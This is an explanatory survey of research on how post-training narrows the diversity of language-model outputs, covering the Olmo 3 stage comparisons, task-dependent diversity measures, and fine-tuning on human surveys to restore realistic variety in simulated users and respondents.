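Suppose a judge accepts 90% of plain travel answers as human, 80% of vague ones and 60% of complaints, because complaints are less common and look odd on their own. If the replies are mixed in the same proportions as real users' replies, the judge accepts 81% of them. After the tuning in the earlier example, 78% of replies are plain, 17% are vague and 5% are complaints, and the judge accepts about 87%. The replies are now judged more realistic, although the simulator produces only a quarter as many complaints as real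 users do. A judge who sees one reply at a time cannot detect the shortage of complaints, just as such a judge cannot detect the lack of variety in the always-plain simulator.

The inference fails if raters' idea of a good reply differs from what users write. Raters usually judge an assistant's answers, and may reward polite, complete sentences that make a simulated user easy to spot. That would fit Kang and colleagues' results, in which most post-trained models were both less varied and less like people. A trade-off is more likely when training rewards a model for seeming human, as in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' training with a Turing-style judge, or when a selector keeps the most typical of a base model's messages. Researchers could test this by having judges rate how human real users' messages seem, then checking whether messages that are more probable under a base model get higher ratings.

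## Where diversity is lost across fifteen tasks, and when the loss matters

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares the stages of post-training in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions, to find out which stage removes variety. Full post-training removed almost two thirds of the variety in the meaning of the models' answers. Much of that variety disappeared before preference tuning began, so the fine-tuning data probably matter too. How much the loss matters depends on the task. It does little harm when someone wants one good summary, and more when someone wants story ideas or a range of views.

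### Three routes from one base model

All 13 models in the study have 7 billion parameters and come from the same base model.

The Think route begins with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, generated by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then uses DPO on about 200,000 pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The Instruct route has the same three stages but different data. Its supervised fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model and uses about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from sources including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The RL-Zero route skips the first two stages and has six versions, which differ in their rewards or training length.

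Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The 15 tasks cover mathematics, programming, summarization, following instructions, stories and contested questions. Karouzos and colleagues scored only the Think models' final answers, without their reasoning. The base model's semantic diversity was somewhat higher at 1.0, the temperature its developers recommend, so using 0.6 if anything makes the losses look slightly smaller.

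### Scoring sixteen answers

For semantic diversity, or variety of meaning, a program computes the similarity between every two answers, as it does for the Vendi score. Identical answers have a similarity of 1, and the score is

D = 1 − average similarity over all pairs.

Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. Suppose they fall into two groups of eight, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0.4 between the groups. The 64 pairs that cross the groups each contribute 0.6, so D is 64 × 0.6 / 120, or 0.32. The base model's average D over the 15 tasks is also 0.32.

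For lexical diversity, a program counts the different words in all 16 answers and divides by the number it would expect from random draws:

EAD = U / {V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T]}.

U is the number of different words, T the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 10, ten random draws yield 6.5 different words on average, so a ten-word text with five different words scores 5/6.5, or 0.77. Like MATTR in MirrorBench, the formula corrects for text length. The final score averages the results for single words and sequences of two to five words.

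Sixteen retellings of one plot in fresh words would score high on lexical diversity and low on semantic diversity.

### Which stage removes the variety

The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
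| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Raters' preferences and the reinforcement learning objective cannot directly explain the loss in the Think route, because nearly all of it came before the stages that involve them. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data. Two related teacher models tend to give similar answers, and supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its training data.

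The Instruct route strengthens this argument. It shows a 38% loss relative to the base model, but its training began from the Think model that had already lost 62%. Supervised fine-tuning on different data therefore raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level, so the same method can evidently either reduce diversity or increase it.

The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the data's variety, because the two routes also differ in their starting points, in whether the answers include reasoning, and in the kinds of task they cover. The named sources for Instruct are also all OpenAI models, which is not an especially broad range. Karouzos and colleagues describe the Think route's larger loss at this stage as uniform across the 15 tasks, but their detailed results show two exceptions, IFEval and WildBench. Both routes end at nearly the same level, so the data seem to affect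 when variety is lost more than how much remains.

DPO reduced diversity mostly in the Instruct route, perhaps because the Think model had little diversity left to lose. DPO concentrates output on the highest-scoring answers, which has less effect when the answers are already similar. But the preference data also differed between the routes, so this explanation is uncertain too.

Reinforcement learning can leave most diversity intact, as it did in the RL-Zero models. But most of these models changed little in other ways, so they would naturally keep their variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. One version trained longer on code improved from 2% to 67% on HumanEval, a programming test. Its overall diversity stayed at about the base level, but its correct programs were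 very similar to one another.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares models given supervised fine-tuning on diverse examples with models fine-tuned on examples similar to one another, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The models fine-tuned on diverse examples performed better on new problems, so the choice of fine-tuning data still has an effect after reinforcement learning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) shows that the amount of fine-tuning matters too. When it increased from moderate to excessive, the model's average uncertainty about the next token fell from 0.184 to 0.024. Accuracy on a single attempt at mathematics problems barely rose, from 15.2% to 15.8%, while the gain from allowing several attempts shrank from 15.3 to 11.2 percentage points. This resembles the drop in lexical diversity that Zhu and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned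 their mental health simulator on more sessions.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out reasoning narrows the answers. They made the Think models skip it by supplying an empty reasoning section, and report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their scores support this for mathematics, and roughly for most other tasks, but not for summarization. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, semantic diversity rose from 0.09 to 0.22, close to the base model's 0.28, and on Reddit posts it doubled. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the recovered variety may be mistakes.

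### Earlier evidence from summarization

Before these releases, researchers had mostly looked for the loss at the reward stage. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs. RLHF made the outputs for a single input much less varied. On some measures it also reduced variety across inputs, though by less, which suggests that the model wrote more uniformly whatever the input.

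Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF improved performance, including on news articles unlike the training posts, and concluded that current methods trade diversity against the ability to handle new inputs. They compared the RLHF model with the supervised model, so they could not detect any diversity lost earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.

This matters for the other task they studied, instruction following, where the supervised model had learned from the answers of a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. If the account based on Olmo 3 is right, such a model may have little variety left for RLHF to remove, so a comparison that starts from it could miss most of the loss.

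*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) also separated the stages and found that supervised and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of finished texts.

### Mathematics, summaries, stories and contested questions

MirrorBench's diversity results changed direction from one dataset to another. In Olmo 3, semantic diversity fell on every task, but lexical diversity did not.

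| | Semantic: base | Think | Instruct | Lexical: base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

In mathematics, solutions should agree on the final answer, but variety is still useful for majority voting, which samples many solutions and takes the most common answer. Voting over 16 solutions raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%, but added only 0.4 percentage points to Think's 93%. Think gained less partly because it had less room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and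 7 for the Think model without its reasoning, whose correct solutions were half as diverse.

Voting also depends on the most common answer being right. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, it lowered every model's accuracy.

Summarization had some of the largest losses. Think lost 80% of its semantic diversity on XSum, while a model judge's preference for its summaries over the reference summaries rose from 27% to 96%. Two good summaries of an article should have much the same content, so the loss matters little to a reader who wants only one.

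Lexical and semantic diversity diverge most clearly in stories. From the base model to Think, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By the Vendi score, the 16 stories were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories before post-training and 2.6 after. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models use varied words for nearly the same content. Kang and colleagues saw a smaller version of this pattern in Mistral's simulated WildChat messages.

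The rise in lexical diversity may reflect the base model as much as post-training. A base model can start repeating its own sentences, especially at a low temperature, which lowers its score even if its 16 stories are quite different from one another. At the recommended temperature, the base model's lexical score was 0.36 instead of 0.23.

GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, preferred each final model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, though the base model is an easy opponent because it has not learned to carry out requests. On the Instruct route, stories already won 93% of comparisons after supervised fine-tuning, with a semantic diversity of 0.28. Later training raised the win rate by about four percentage points and lowered diversity to 0.20. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity but mostly won only about half the time.

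### Which views disappear

The Think model lost 78% of its semantic diversity on PRISM, a collection of conversations, many of them about values and controversial subjects. Karouzos and colleagues consider this kind of loss potentially harmful because people legitimately disagree about these subjects.

The score does not show which views were lost. Sixteen answers that each list the same arguments for and against a policy would look nearly identical, even though they include both sides. Karouzos and colleagues therefore used another model to classify whether pairs of answers imply or contradict each other. On their scale, 1 is neutral and higher scores mean more contradiction. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers still contradicted one another somewhat, but this could reflect either different opinions or incoherence.

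Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the loss of views directly. They used questions about everyday decisions between two actions, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side. They then tested the models on new questions, both alone and with a prompt containing a description of one side and instructions to answer accordingly.

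The side favoured in training soon dominated the models' answers when the prompt did not mention a side. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when asked. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF, so one-sided data can narrow a model under any of these methods, although the researchers did not try every method on every model. The effect also spread to areas of life that the training had not covered and, later in training, to answers in the models' own words.

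The models usually failed because they could no longer identify which option matched the requested view. They seldom identified the right option and then chose another. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged, so a narrow default and an inability to depart from it are separate problems. For a user simulator, the inability would be worse, because a developer could no longer correct the default by asking for a different kind of user.

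Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on data that favored one side of a single value, whereas commercial training combines many aims. Their experiment shows what one-sided data can do, but not how far the same effect has occurred in any released model.

### Losing wrong answers and narrowing among right ones

A model's answers can become less varied because it stops making mistakes. If a base model gives 8 correct and 8 wrong answers to a mathematics problem, and the trained model gives 16 correct ones, semantic diversity may fall even though the trained model can still use every valid method.

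To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones. If training only removed errors, the second score would stay the same. They used tasks whose answers a program can check, such as IFEval, which tests whether a text follows instructions about things like format, and MBPP, which asks for short Python programs.

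| | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all answers | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.154 |
| IFEval, correct answers only | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.155 |
| MBPP, all answers | 0.291 | 0.089 | 0.069 |
| MBPP, correct answers only | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.058 |

On IFEval, diversity drops almost as much among correct answers as among all answers, so most of the loss comes from correct answers becoming less varied. On MBPP, more of the loss comes from removing wrong answers.

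Karouzos and colleagues report that genuine narrowing, meaning the loss of diversity among correct answers, accounts for 83.4% of the total loss on IFEval and 38% on MBPP. The scores in the table give higher shares. For Think on IFEval, diversity drops by 0.146 among correct answers and 0.153 among all answers, so the share is 95%. The same calculation gives 91% for Instruct on IFEval, and 65% for Think and 62% for Instruct on MBPP. The remaining 38% of Instruct's drop on MBPP came from removing errors. This matches the published figure, so the two parts may have been swapped. If the table is right, genuine narrowing is the larger part of the loss on both tasks.

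On HumanEval, by contrast, only about a tenth of the drop is real narrowing by this measure. The base model wrote very few working programs, so nearly all of its variety came from failures. These comparisons are also a little uneven, because the score for correct answers covers only problems a model solved at least twice, and each model solved a different set.

Errors can make text more realistic when a model imitates people. Unlike a mathematics tutor, a simulated pupil should sometimes give wrong answers, because real pupils do. Removing those answers reduces realism as well as diversity.

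### Counting only useful variety

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines quality and variety in one score, called effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, the score is the number of different acceptable outputs divided by the total number of outputs. Suppose two models each write 16 programs. Two of the first model's programs run, and they do different things, so it scores 2/16, or 0.13. Twelve of the second model's programs run, and they do five different things between them, so it scores 5/16, or 0.31. Programs that fail don't raise a model's score, however varied they are.

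Researchers tested families of Llama models on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. Preference-tuned models often looked less varied on measures that ignore quality, but they had higher effective diversity, which accounts for quality, than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning. Their working programs were less varied in what they did, but their effective diversity was higher because many more of their programs worked.

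The programming result depends partly on how the score treats failures. Shypula and colleagues compare programs in pairs to allow for different numbers of working programs, and they count a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote eight identical working programs and eight broken ones would therefore score 64/120, or 0.53, while one that wrote sixteen identical working programs would score zero. A base model with very few working programs gains little from this rule, and a model that succeeds half the time gains the most. The score for stories avoids the problem by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of each, and the preference-tuned models scored higher on stories too.

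A preference-tuned model can be the better choice for someone who wants many usable ideas, even if its good answers to each prompt vary less than they might have.

### Eight types of task

All these studies need a rule for when two answers are different. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue that the rule should depend on the task. They distinguish eight types of task and describe what counts as a meaningful difference in each.

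They also propose task-dependent sampling, which applies these definitions when a model writes. The model first identifies the prompt's task type, then receives an instruction about what to vary. For a story, the instruction mentions tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure. For a question with one correct answer, it says to keep the answer the same.

The last three columns of the table show how many meaningfully different answers Claude-4-Sonnet gave out of five, as counted by model judges. For the first, it answered the prompt five separate times at its highest temperature. For the second, a single prompt asked for five different responses. For the third, that prompt also specified what should differ.

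| Type of task | Example | What counts as different | Separate answers | Five "different" answers | Told what to vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing; the answers should agree | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Several correct answers | Name a Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer | 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | Another option | 2.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
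| Problem with one solution | How many divisors 196 has | Another method | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | Another solution or strategy | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot or tone | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
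| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Another view | 1.3 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

As with verbalized sampling, most of the gain came from requesting several answers at once. Specifying what to vary helped most with creative writing and advice. For GPT-4o, it also prevented unwanted variety. When asked for five different responses to a question with one correct answer, GPT-4o gave 1.9 different answers on average. When told that there was only one correct answer, it always gave the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because most of these questions came from a test on which GPT-4o is right less than 40% of the time.

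The counts for creative writing and advice are larger partly because the instructions to the writer and the judge define difference in nearly the same words. A model told to change a story's tone is likely to satisfy a judge told to look for changes of tone. It would take separate evidence to show whether readers would find the stories equally fresh.

### What people regard as different

To check the definitions, Jain and colleagues had 22 people compare 105 pairs of GPT-4o's responses. Half of the participants decided without guidance whether a user would see a meaningful difference. The other half received the definition for the relevant type of task. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the definitions largely agree with what people notice without them. The study left out problems with a single solution because several participants did not know enough mathematics to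 compare the methods.

Model judges that received the definitions also agreed well with the people who had not seen them.

| Measure | Correlation with people, all tasks | Creative writing only |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges with task definitions | 0.90–0.94 | 0.67–0.87 |
| Difference in meaning, from lists of numbers | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Difference in vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The guided judges did best overall, but in creative writing the ordinary measure of meaning did better than two of the three judges. Karouzos and colleagues used the same kind of measure for stories, so this gives some support to their finding that stories became more alike. People agreed less often about creative writing than about any other type.

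The study has only 15 pairs for each type of task, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The results for all tasks together may also overstate how well the guided judges do. For example, telling them that a question has one correct answer and that different wording is irrelevant makes pairs of answers to that question easy to judge.

### How much of the trade-off comes from the measures

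Jain and colleagues argue that the apparent trade-off between quality and diversity can come from using the same measures for every task. They scored GPT-4o's responses under several sampling methods. When they measured diversity by differences in vocabulary and quality by a general reward model's score, more diversity came with much lower quality. Most of the trade-off disappeared when they counted meaningful differences and graded quality with a checklist written for each prompt.

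One of their examples shows how a general reward model can create a trade-off. The prompt asks for a number between 1 and 100. The reward model gives 0.35 to a response of 42 and −0.25 to a response of 6, although both answers are equally good. With such scores, a program that picks all numbers equally often must score worse than one that always picks 42. The checklist gives both responses full marks. The reward model may score 42 higher because it is the more familiar number, in line with the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in raters.

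The checklist has the opposite weakness, because it could miss a real loss of quality. Its criteria include whether a response contains an actual joke, suits all ages and is concise, so a dull joke could meet them all. The grades also run only from 1 to 5, and many responses score well. The evidence therefore shows that unsuitable measures exaggerate the trade-off, but not that there is no trade-off.

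It was also more noticeable for the two smaller open models. They identified the task type correctly only about half the time, compared with 82% to 86% for the commercial models, so they often received the wrong instruction.

In another preliminary experiment, Jain and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and with reinforcement learning. The number of meaningfully different answers did not collapse, and sometimes rose. But this model had already been through post-training so, as with the fine-tuned Think model in Olmo 3, much of the loss of diversity may have happened before the experiment began.

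### Good text and human text

These studies measure whether varied text is good, not whether it resembles what people write. A judge's preference for Olmo 3's polished stories over the base model's doesn't show that a person could have written them. In Kang and colleagues' results, instruction-tuned models are better assistants than base models but usually write less convincing user messages.

The right amount of diversity also differs. Shypula and colleagues look for as many acceptable outputs as possible, while Karouzos and colleagues measure losses relative to the base model, whose outputs may be more varied than human writing. We would need stories written by 16 people from the same prompt to tell how much of the fall from 0.54 to 0.20 made the collection less like human writing.

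Playing a user does not fit neatly into any of the eight task types either. The meaningful differences would be in what the user does, such as complaining or leaving early, and a count of distinct answers cannot show whether the model produces each behaviour as often as real users do.

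## Fine-tuning on human surveys and programs: when realism restores diversity

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety in Olmo 3's Think model, but it can also bring a model's diversity to the human level, whether the model started out more or less diverse than people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han explain why in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026). They prove that a model whose answers closely match the human distribution must also be about as diverse as people, and use opinion surveys and computer programs to test how much training data this takes. The proof applies to distributional realism, not judged realism.

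### Collision probability and the effective number of answers

Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C(P) = Σ P(x)².

Real users of the travel assistant answer plainly with probability 0.5, vaguely with 0.3 and with a complaint with 0.2. The probability C that two of them give the same kind of reply is therefore 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The effective number of answers, 1/C, is the number of equally common answers that would give the same C. For real users it is 2.6.

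Suppose a simulator gives the three kinds of reply with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Its collision probability is 0.665, and its effective number of answers is 1.5. The collision ratio compares it with people:

R = C(model) / C(people) = 0.665 / 0.38 = 1.75.

A ratio of 1 means human-level diversity. A higher ratio means mode collapse, and a lower one means over-dispersion.

Two long texts almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues instead score their similarity from 0 to 1. C is then the average similarity between two independent answers.

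A simulator can be as diverse as real users without being realistic. One that complained 50% of the time, answered vaguely 30% and answered plainly 20% would have an R of exactly 1. Its KL divergence from real users would be 0.27 nats, slightly worse than the 0.25 nats of the simulator with an R of 1.75.

### Why a close match forces human-level diversity

The implication does hold in the other direction. If P is the human distribution and Q the model's, then

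|C(Q) − C(P)| ≤ √KL(P‖Q).

The proof compares a pair of independent answers from people with a pair from the model. The probability that the two answers match can differ between people and the model by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between those distributions. Because the answers in each pair are independent, this divergence is twice the divergence between single answers, so the bound is √KL(P‖Q). The same argument works when C is an average similarity.

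In the travel example, the collision gap is 0.665 − 0.38 = 0.285. The total variation distance between pairs is 0.39, and the bound is √0.25 = 0.50. The bound is loose here, but it tightens as the model improves. If training reduced the divergence from 0.25 to 0.01, the gap could be at most 0.1, and R would lie between 0.74 and 1.26.

Supervised fine-tuning on human answers minimises KL(P‖Q) plus a constant, where P is the distribution of human answers and Q is the model's. With enough data and a capable enough model, it should therefore bring diversity to the human level, so mode collapse is not inevitable in language models or in this kind of training.

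The guarantee applies to whatever distribution the training answers came from, so it is consistent with the loss of variety in Olmo 3's Think model, which learned from other models' output.

Judged realism has no such guarantee, because a judge scores how convincing each reply is on its own, while collision depends on pairs of replies. For example, the always-plain travel simulator has an R of 2.6, which is consistent with the theorem because the simulator's KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

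Preference tuning has no such guarantee either, because its optimal policy may itself be narrower than the human distribution.

### Why small samples can push diversity either way

With little training data, a model can end up too uniform or too varied. To see why, imagine fine-tuning the same model many times on fresh samples of human answers. Let b(x) be the average probability that the resulting models give to answer x, minus the human probability. The average collision gap is then

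average C(Q) − C(P) = variance + Σ b(x)² + 2 Σ P(x) b(x).

The variance term measures how much the models' probabilities differ from run to run. The second term is the squared bias, and the third is the alignment between the bias and human behaviour. The formula follows because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance.

Variance and squared bias are never negative, so they always push towards mode collapse. The alignment term is positive when the models give too much probability to answers that are common among people, and negative when they give those answers too little. The table shows two possible average models for the travel example and leaves out variance.

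| Average model | Plain, vague, complaint | Squared bias | Alignment | Collision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours plain answers | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | +0.135 | +0.150 | +0.285 |
| Treats all three alike | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | +0.047 | −0.093 | −0.047 |

In the second row, the negative alignment outweighs the squared bias, so the model is over-dispersed.

Variance matters even for a learner without bias. Consider a program that records n human answers and reproduces their proportions. If three answers are equally common and the program sees six examples, it might record four of one and one of each of the others. Its collision probability would then be 0.50 instead of 0.33. A different sample might favour a different answer, but it would usually be too concentrated as well. The expected ratio for such a program is

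average R = 1 + (N − 1) / n,

where N is the effective number of human answers. For the travel users, ten examples give an average R of 1.16, and a hundred give 1.02. The n here counts only examples of the same situation, so a large dataset can still leave a model short of examples for a rare one. The formula doesn't apply exactly to language models, which carry over what they learn from one prompt to another.

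To measure all three terms, Skobelev and colleagues created two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 10,000 small models, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes.

In the first language, the models started from random weights and, before training, spread their probability widely, with an average R of about 0.24. They were still over-dispersed after training on the smallest sample, which had 32,000 sequences. At most larger sample sizes, variance and squared bias outweighed the negative alignment, and the models became too repetitive.

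In the second language, the researchers first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens, which raised the average R to 5.2. After training on 500 sequences from the language itself, R was still about 4.5. Variance accounted for most of the excess, and the alignment term had turned negative. It was positive again only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, where it explained at most 31% of the excess. A model's starting point therefore affects how its diversity changes, but does not determine the sign of the alignment term after training.

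Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, also found that the same small dataset can lead to errors in either direction. They used a South Korean survey in which people rated the accuracy of true and false claims about COVID-19. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the answers of 74 respondents, simulated the other 1,392, and measured how strongly 12 characteristics, such as education and political orientation, correlated with the ability to tell true claims from false ones. The correlations averaged half their real size when the model wrote its answers as text, and 28% above their real size when a small added network chose among the answer options. These figures measure relationships between variables, not the variety of answers, but they suggest that technical choices matter a lot when data are scarce.

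### Three opinion surveys

Skobelev and colleagues' main test on human data used two US surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), and the international World Values Survey (WVS). They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, changing less than 1% of the parameters in each.

Each prompt describes a demographic group in the second person, with details such as age, sex, region and education, then asks a survey question with lettered options. The model's probabilities for the letters give its collision probability. The human collision probability is the share of respondent pairs in that group who chose the same answer. The researchers computed R for every combination of question and group with at least 60 respondents, about 34,000 in all, and took the median for each survey.

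The table gives the median R before fine-tuning and the highest median at any training size.

| | GSS: before | Highest | WVS: before | Highest | ANES: before | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 2.42 | 1.92 | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 2.02 | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 2.92 | 2.72 | 2.53 | 2.43 |

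Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, so their effective number of answers was between one third and two thirds of the human number. After training on all the data, every median ratio was between 0.99 and 1.02. In versions trained with early stopping to avoid overfitting, all 12 medians stayed within 10% of 1 with more than about 3,000 training examples, each of which is one person's answer to one question.

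Qwen3.5-2B started with almost exactly human-level diversity on the GSS. Training on small samples made it too uniform, raising its R to 2.22, before more data brought R back to 1. It also became too uniform for a time on the other two surveys. The decomposition shows that small samples can have this effect, but not which term caused it here. Identifying the term would require repeating the fine-tuning with different samples.

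Three thousand examples is not a general threshold. Choi and colleagues had nearly as many, up to 2,664 answers from 74 respondents, and their text-writing model still fitted the population poorly. A median can also hide large errors in both directions on individual questions.

Fine-tuning improved the survey models' median diversity and also brought their answers closer to the human distribution. The median total variation distance between human and model answers was between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning, and between 0.06 and 0.11 after fine-tuning on all the data. A model can have an R of 1 and still distribute its answers differently from people. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B had nearly human-level diversity on the GSS, but its median distance from the human distribution was at least 0.32.

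The human figures include respondents whose answers the models had trained on. When Skobelev and colleagues used only people left out of training, the median ratios were still between 1.01 and 1.08. But those people answered the same questions and came from the same kinds of groups, so this doesn't test whether the models can handle new questions.

### New questions and the limits of temperature

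Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 70% of 1,506 opinion questions from Pew surveys, then tested it on new questions. Jo measured the Wasserstein distance between human and model answers, which reflects how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, for the two to match. On the new questions, the average distance fell from 0.22 before fine-tuning to 0.13 afterwards.

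Jo also tried adjusting the temperature of the original model. The best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this requires already knowing how people answered, which is what the simulation is meant to predict.

Changing the temperature can make a model's distribution of answers match people's only if the model already ranks the answers from most to least likely as people do. In the travel example, the simulator with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 has the right ranking. Applying a temperature of about 3.1 to its whole replies would change these probabilities to 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21, almost exactly the human proportions. But if a simulator complained more often than it answered vaguely, no temperature would reverse that order. Skobelev and colleagues prove more generally that temperature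 can often give a model the human collision probability, but gives it the human distribution only if that distribution is a sharpened or flattened version of the model's own.

### Fifteen models on seven surveys

A larger study, *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), found too little variety in models that mostly had no such training. It introduced SSDataBench, a benchmark that compares simulated survey data with real data, and tested 15 models on seven surveys, four of which follow the same people over time. When the models had only sparse information about each person, they tended to reduce the variety of real populations to a few simple types.

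This agrees with the starting ratios of three of Skobelev and colleagues' four models and does not conflict with their results after fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training on social science data makes simulated populations more realistic. According to Skobelev and colleagues, Xie and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 records, and it improved on surveys outside the training data.

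SSDataBench also tests patterns that a collision ratio cannot detect: relationships between two variables, predictions from several variables, the order of events in people's lives, and how that order relates to their other characteristics. A model could have an R of 1 on every question about marriage, income and health and still combine the answers into implausible life histories.

### The right variety in the wrong people

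Fine-tuning can restore diversity without making simulated individuals more accurate. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's earlier survey answers. Fine-tuning increased the spread of its predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the model became worse at predicting how a particular person differs from the average on a particular question. It recovered about 9% of the stable part of those differences before fine-tuning and less than 4% afterwards.

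Both results can hold at once. If you shuffle the answers to a question among the simulated people, the overall distribution stays the same, and so does the collision probability, but the answers now belong to the wrong people. This matters little to a developer who only needs a realistic crowd, but more to one who needs the simulator to show which users will have trouble with a product.

Models can also produce the right variety of answers overall but assign them to the wrong groups. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) examined how well models reproduce differences between demographic groups in the World Values Survey. In one test, they fine-tuned models towards Mexico, using target answers derived from aggregate survey results. Within Mexico, the average model answer moved closer to the average human answer by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overall score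 for representing groups and their differences fell by 0.010. Aggregate answers contain little information about how people within a country differ, so Skobelev and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect fine-tuning on them to restore those differences.

The training text matters too. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) tested OpinionGPT, a set of models fine-tuned on Reddit posts by groups such as Germans, conservatives and people over 30. The models' answers to World Values Survey questions often varied more than those of the real groups. Reddit users are not a representative sample of those groups, and writing a post is a different task from choosing a survey answer, so a model that fits the posts more closely won't necessarily match the diversity of human survey answers.

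OpinionGPT came closer to people's answers on single questions than a model with a persona prompt, but neither reproduced the relationships between questions. Williams and colleagues computed how strongly each model's answers to each pair of questions correlated across groups, then compared the pattern of correlations with that of real respondents. Agreement was 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for the persona prompt, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the real respondents.

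Statistical realism is also a poor indicator of how well a model predicts people's reactions to a change. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three models to simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The models' realism correlated only weakly with how accurately they estimated the effects of the treatments. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made those estimates worse. Developers therefore have reason to be cautious about using a realistic simulator to predict how users would respond to a redesigned assistant.

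### Programs that people wrote

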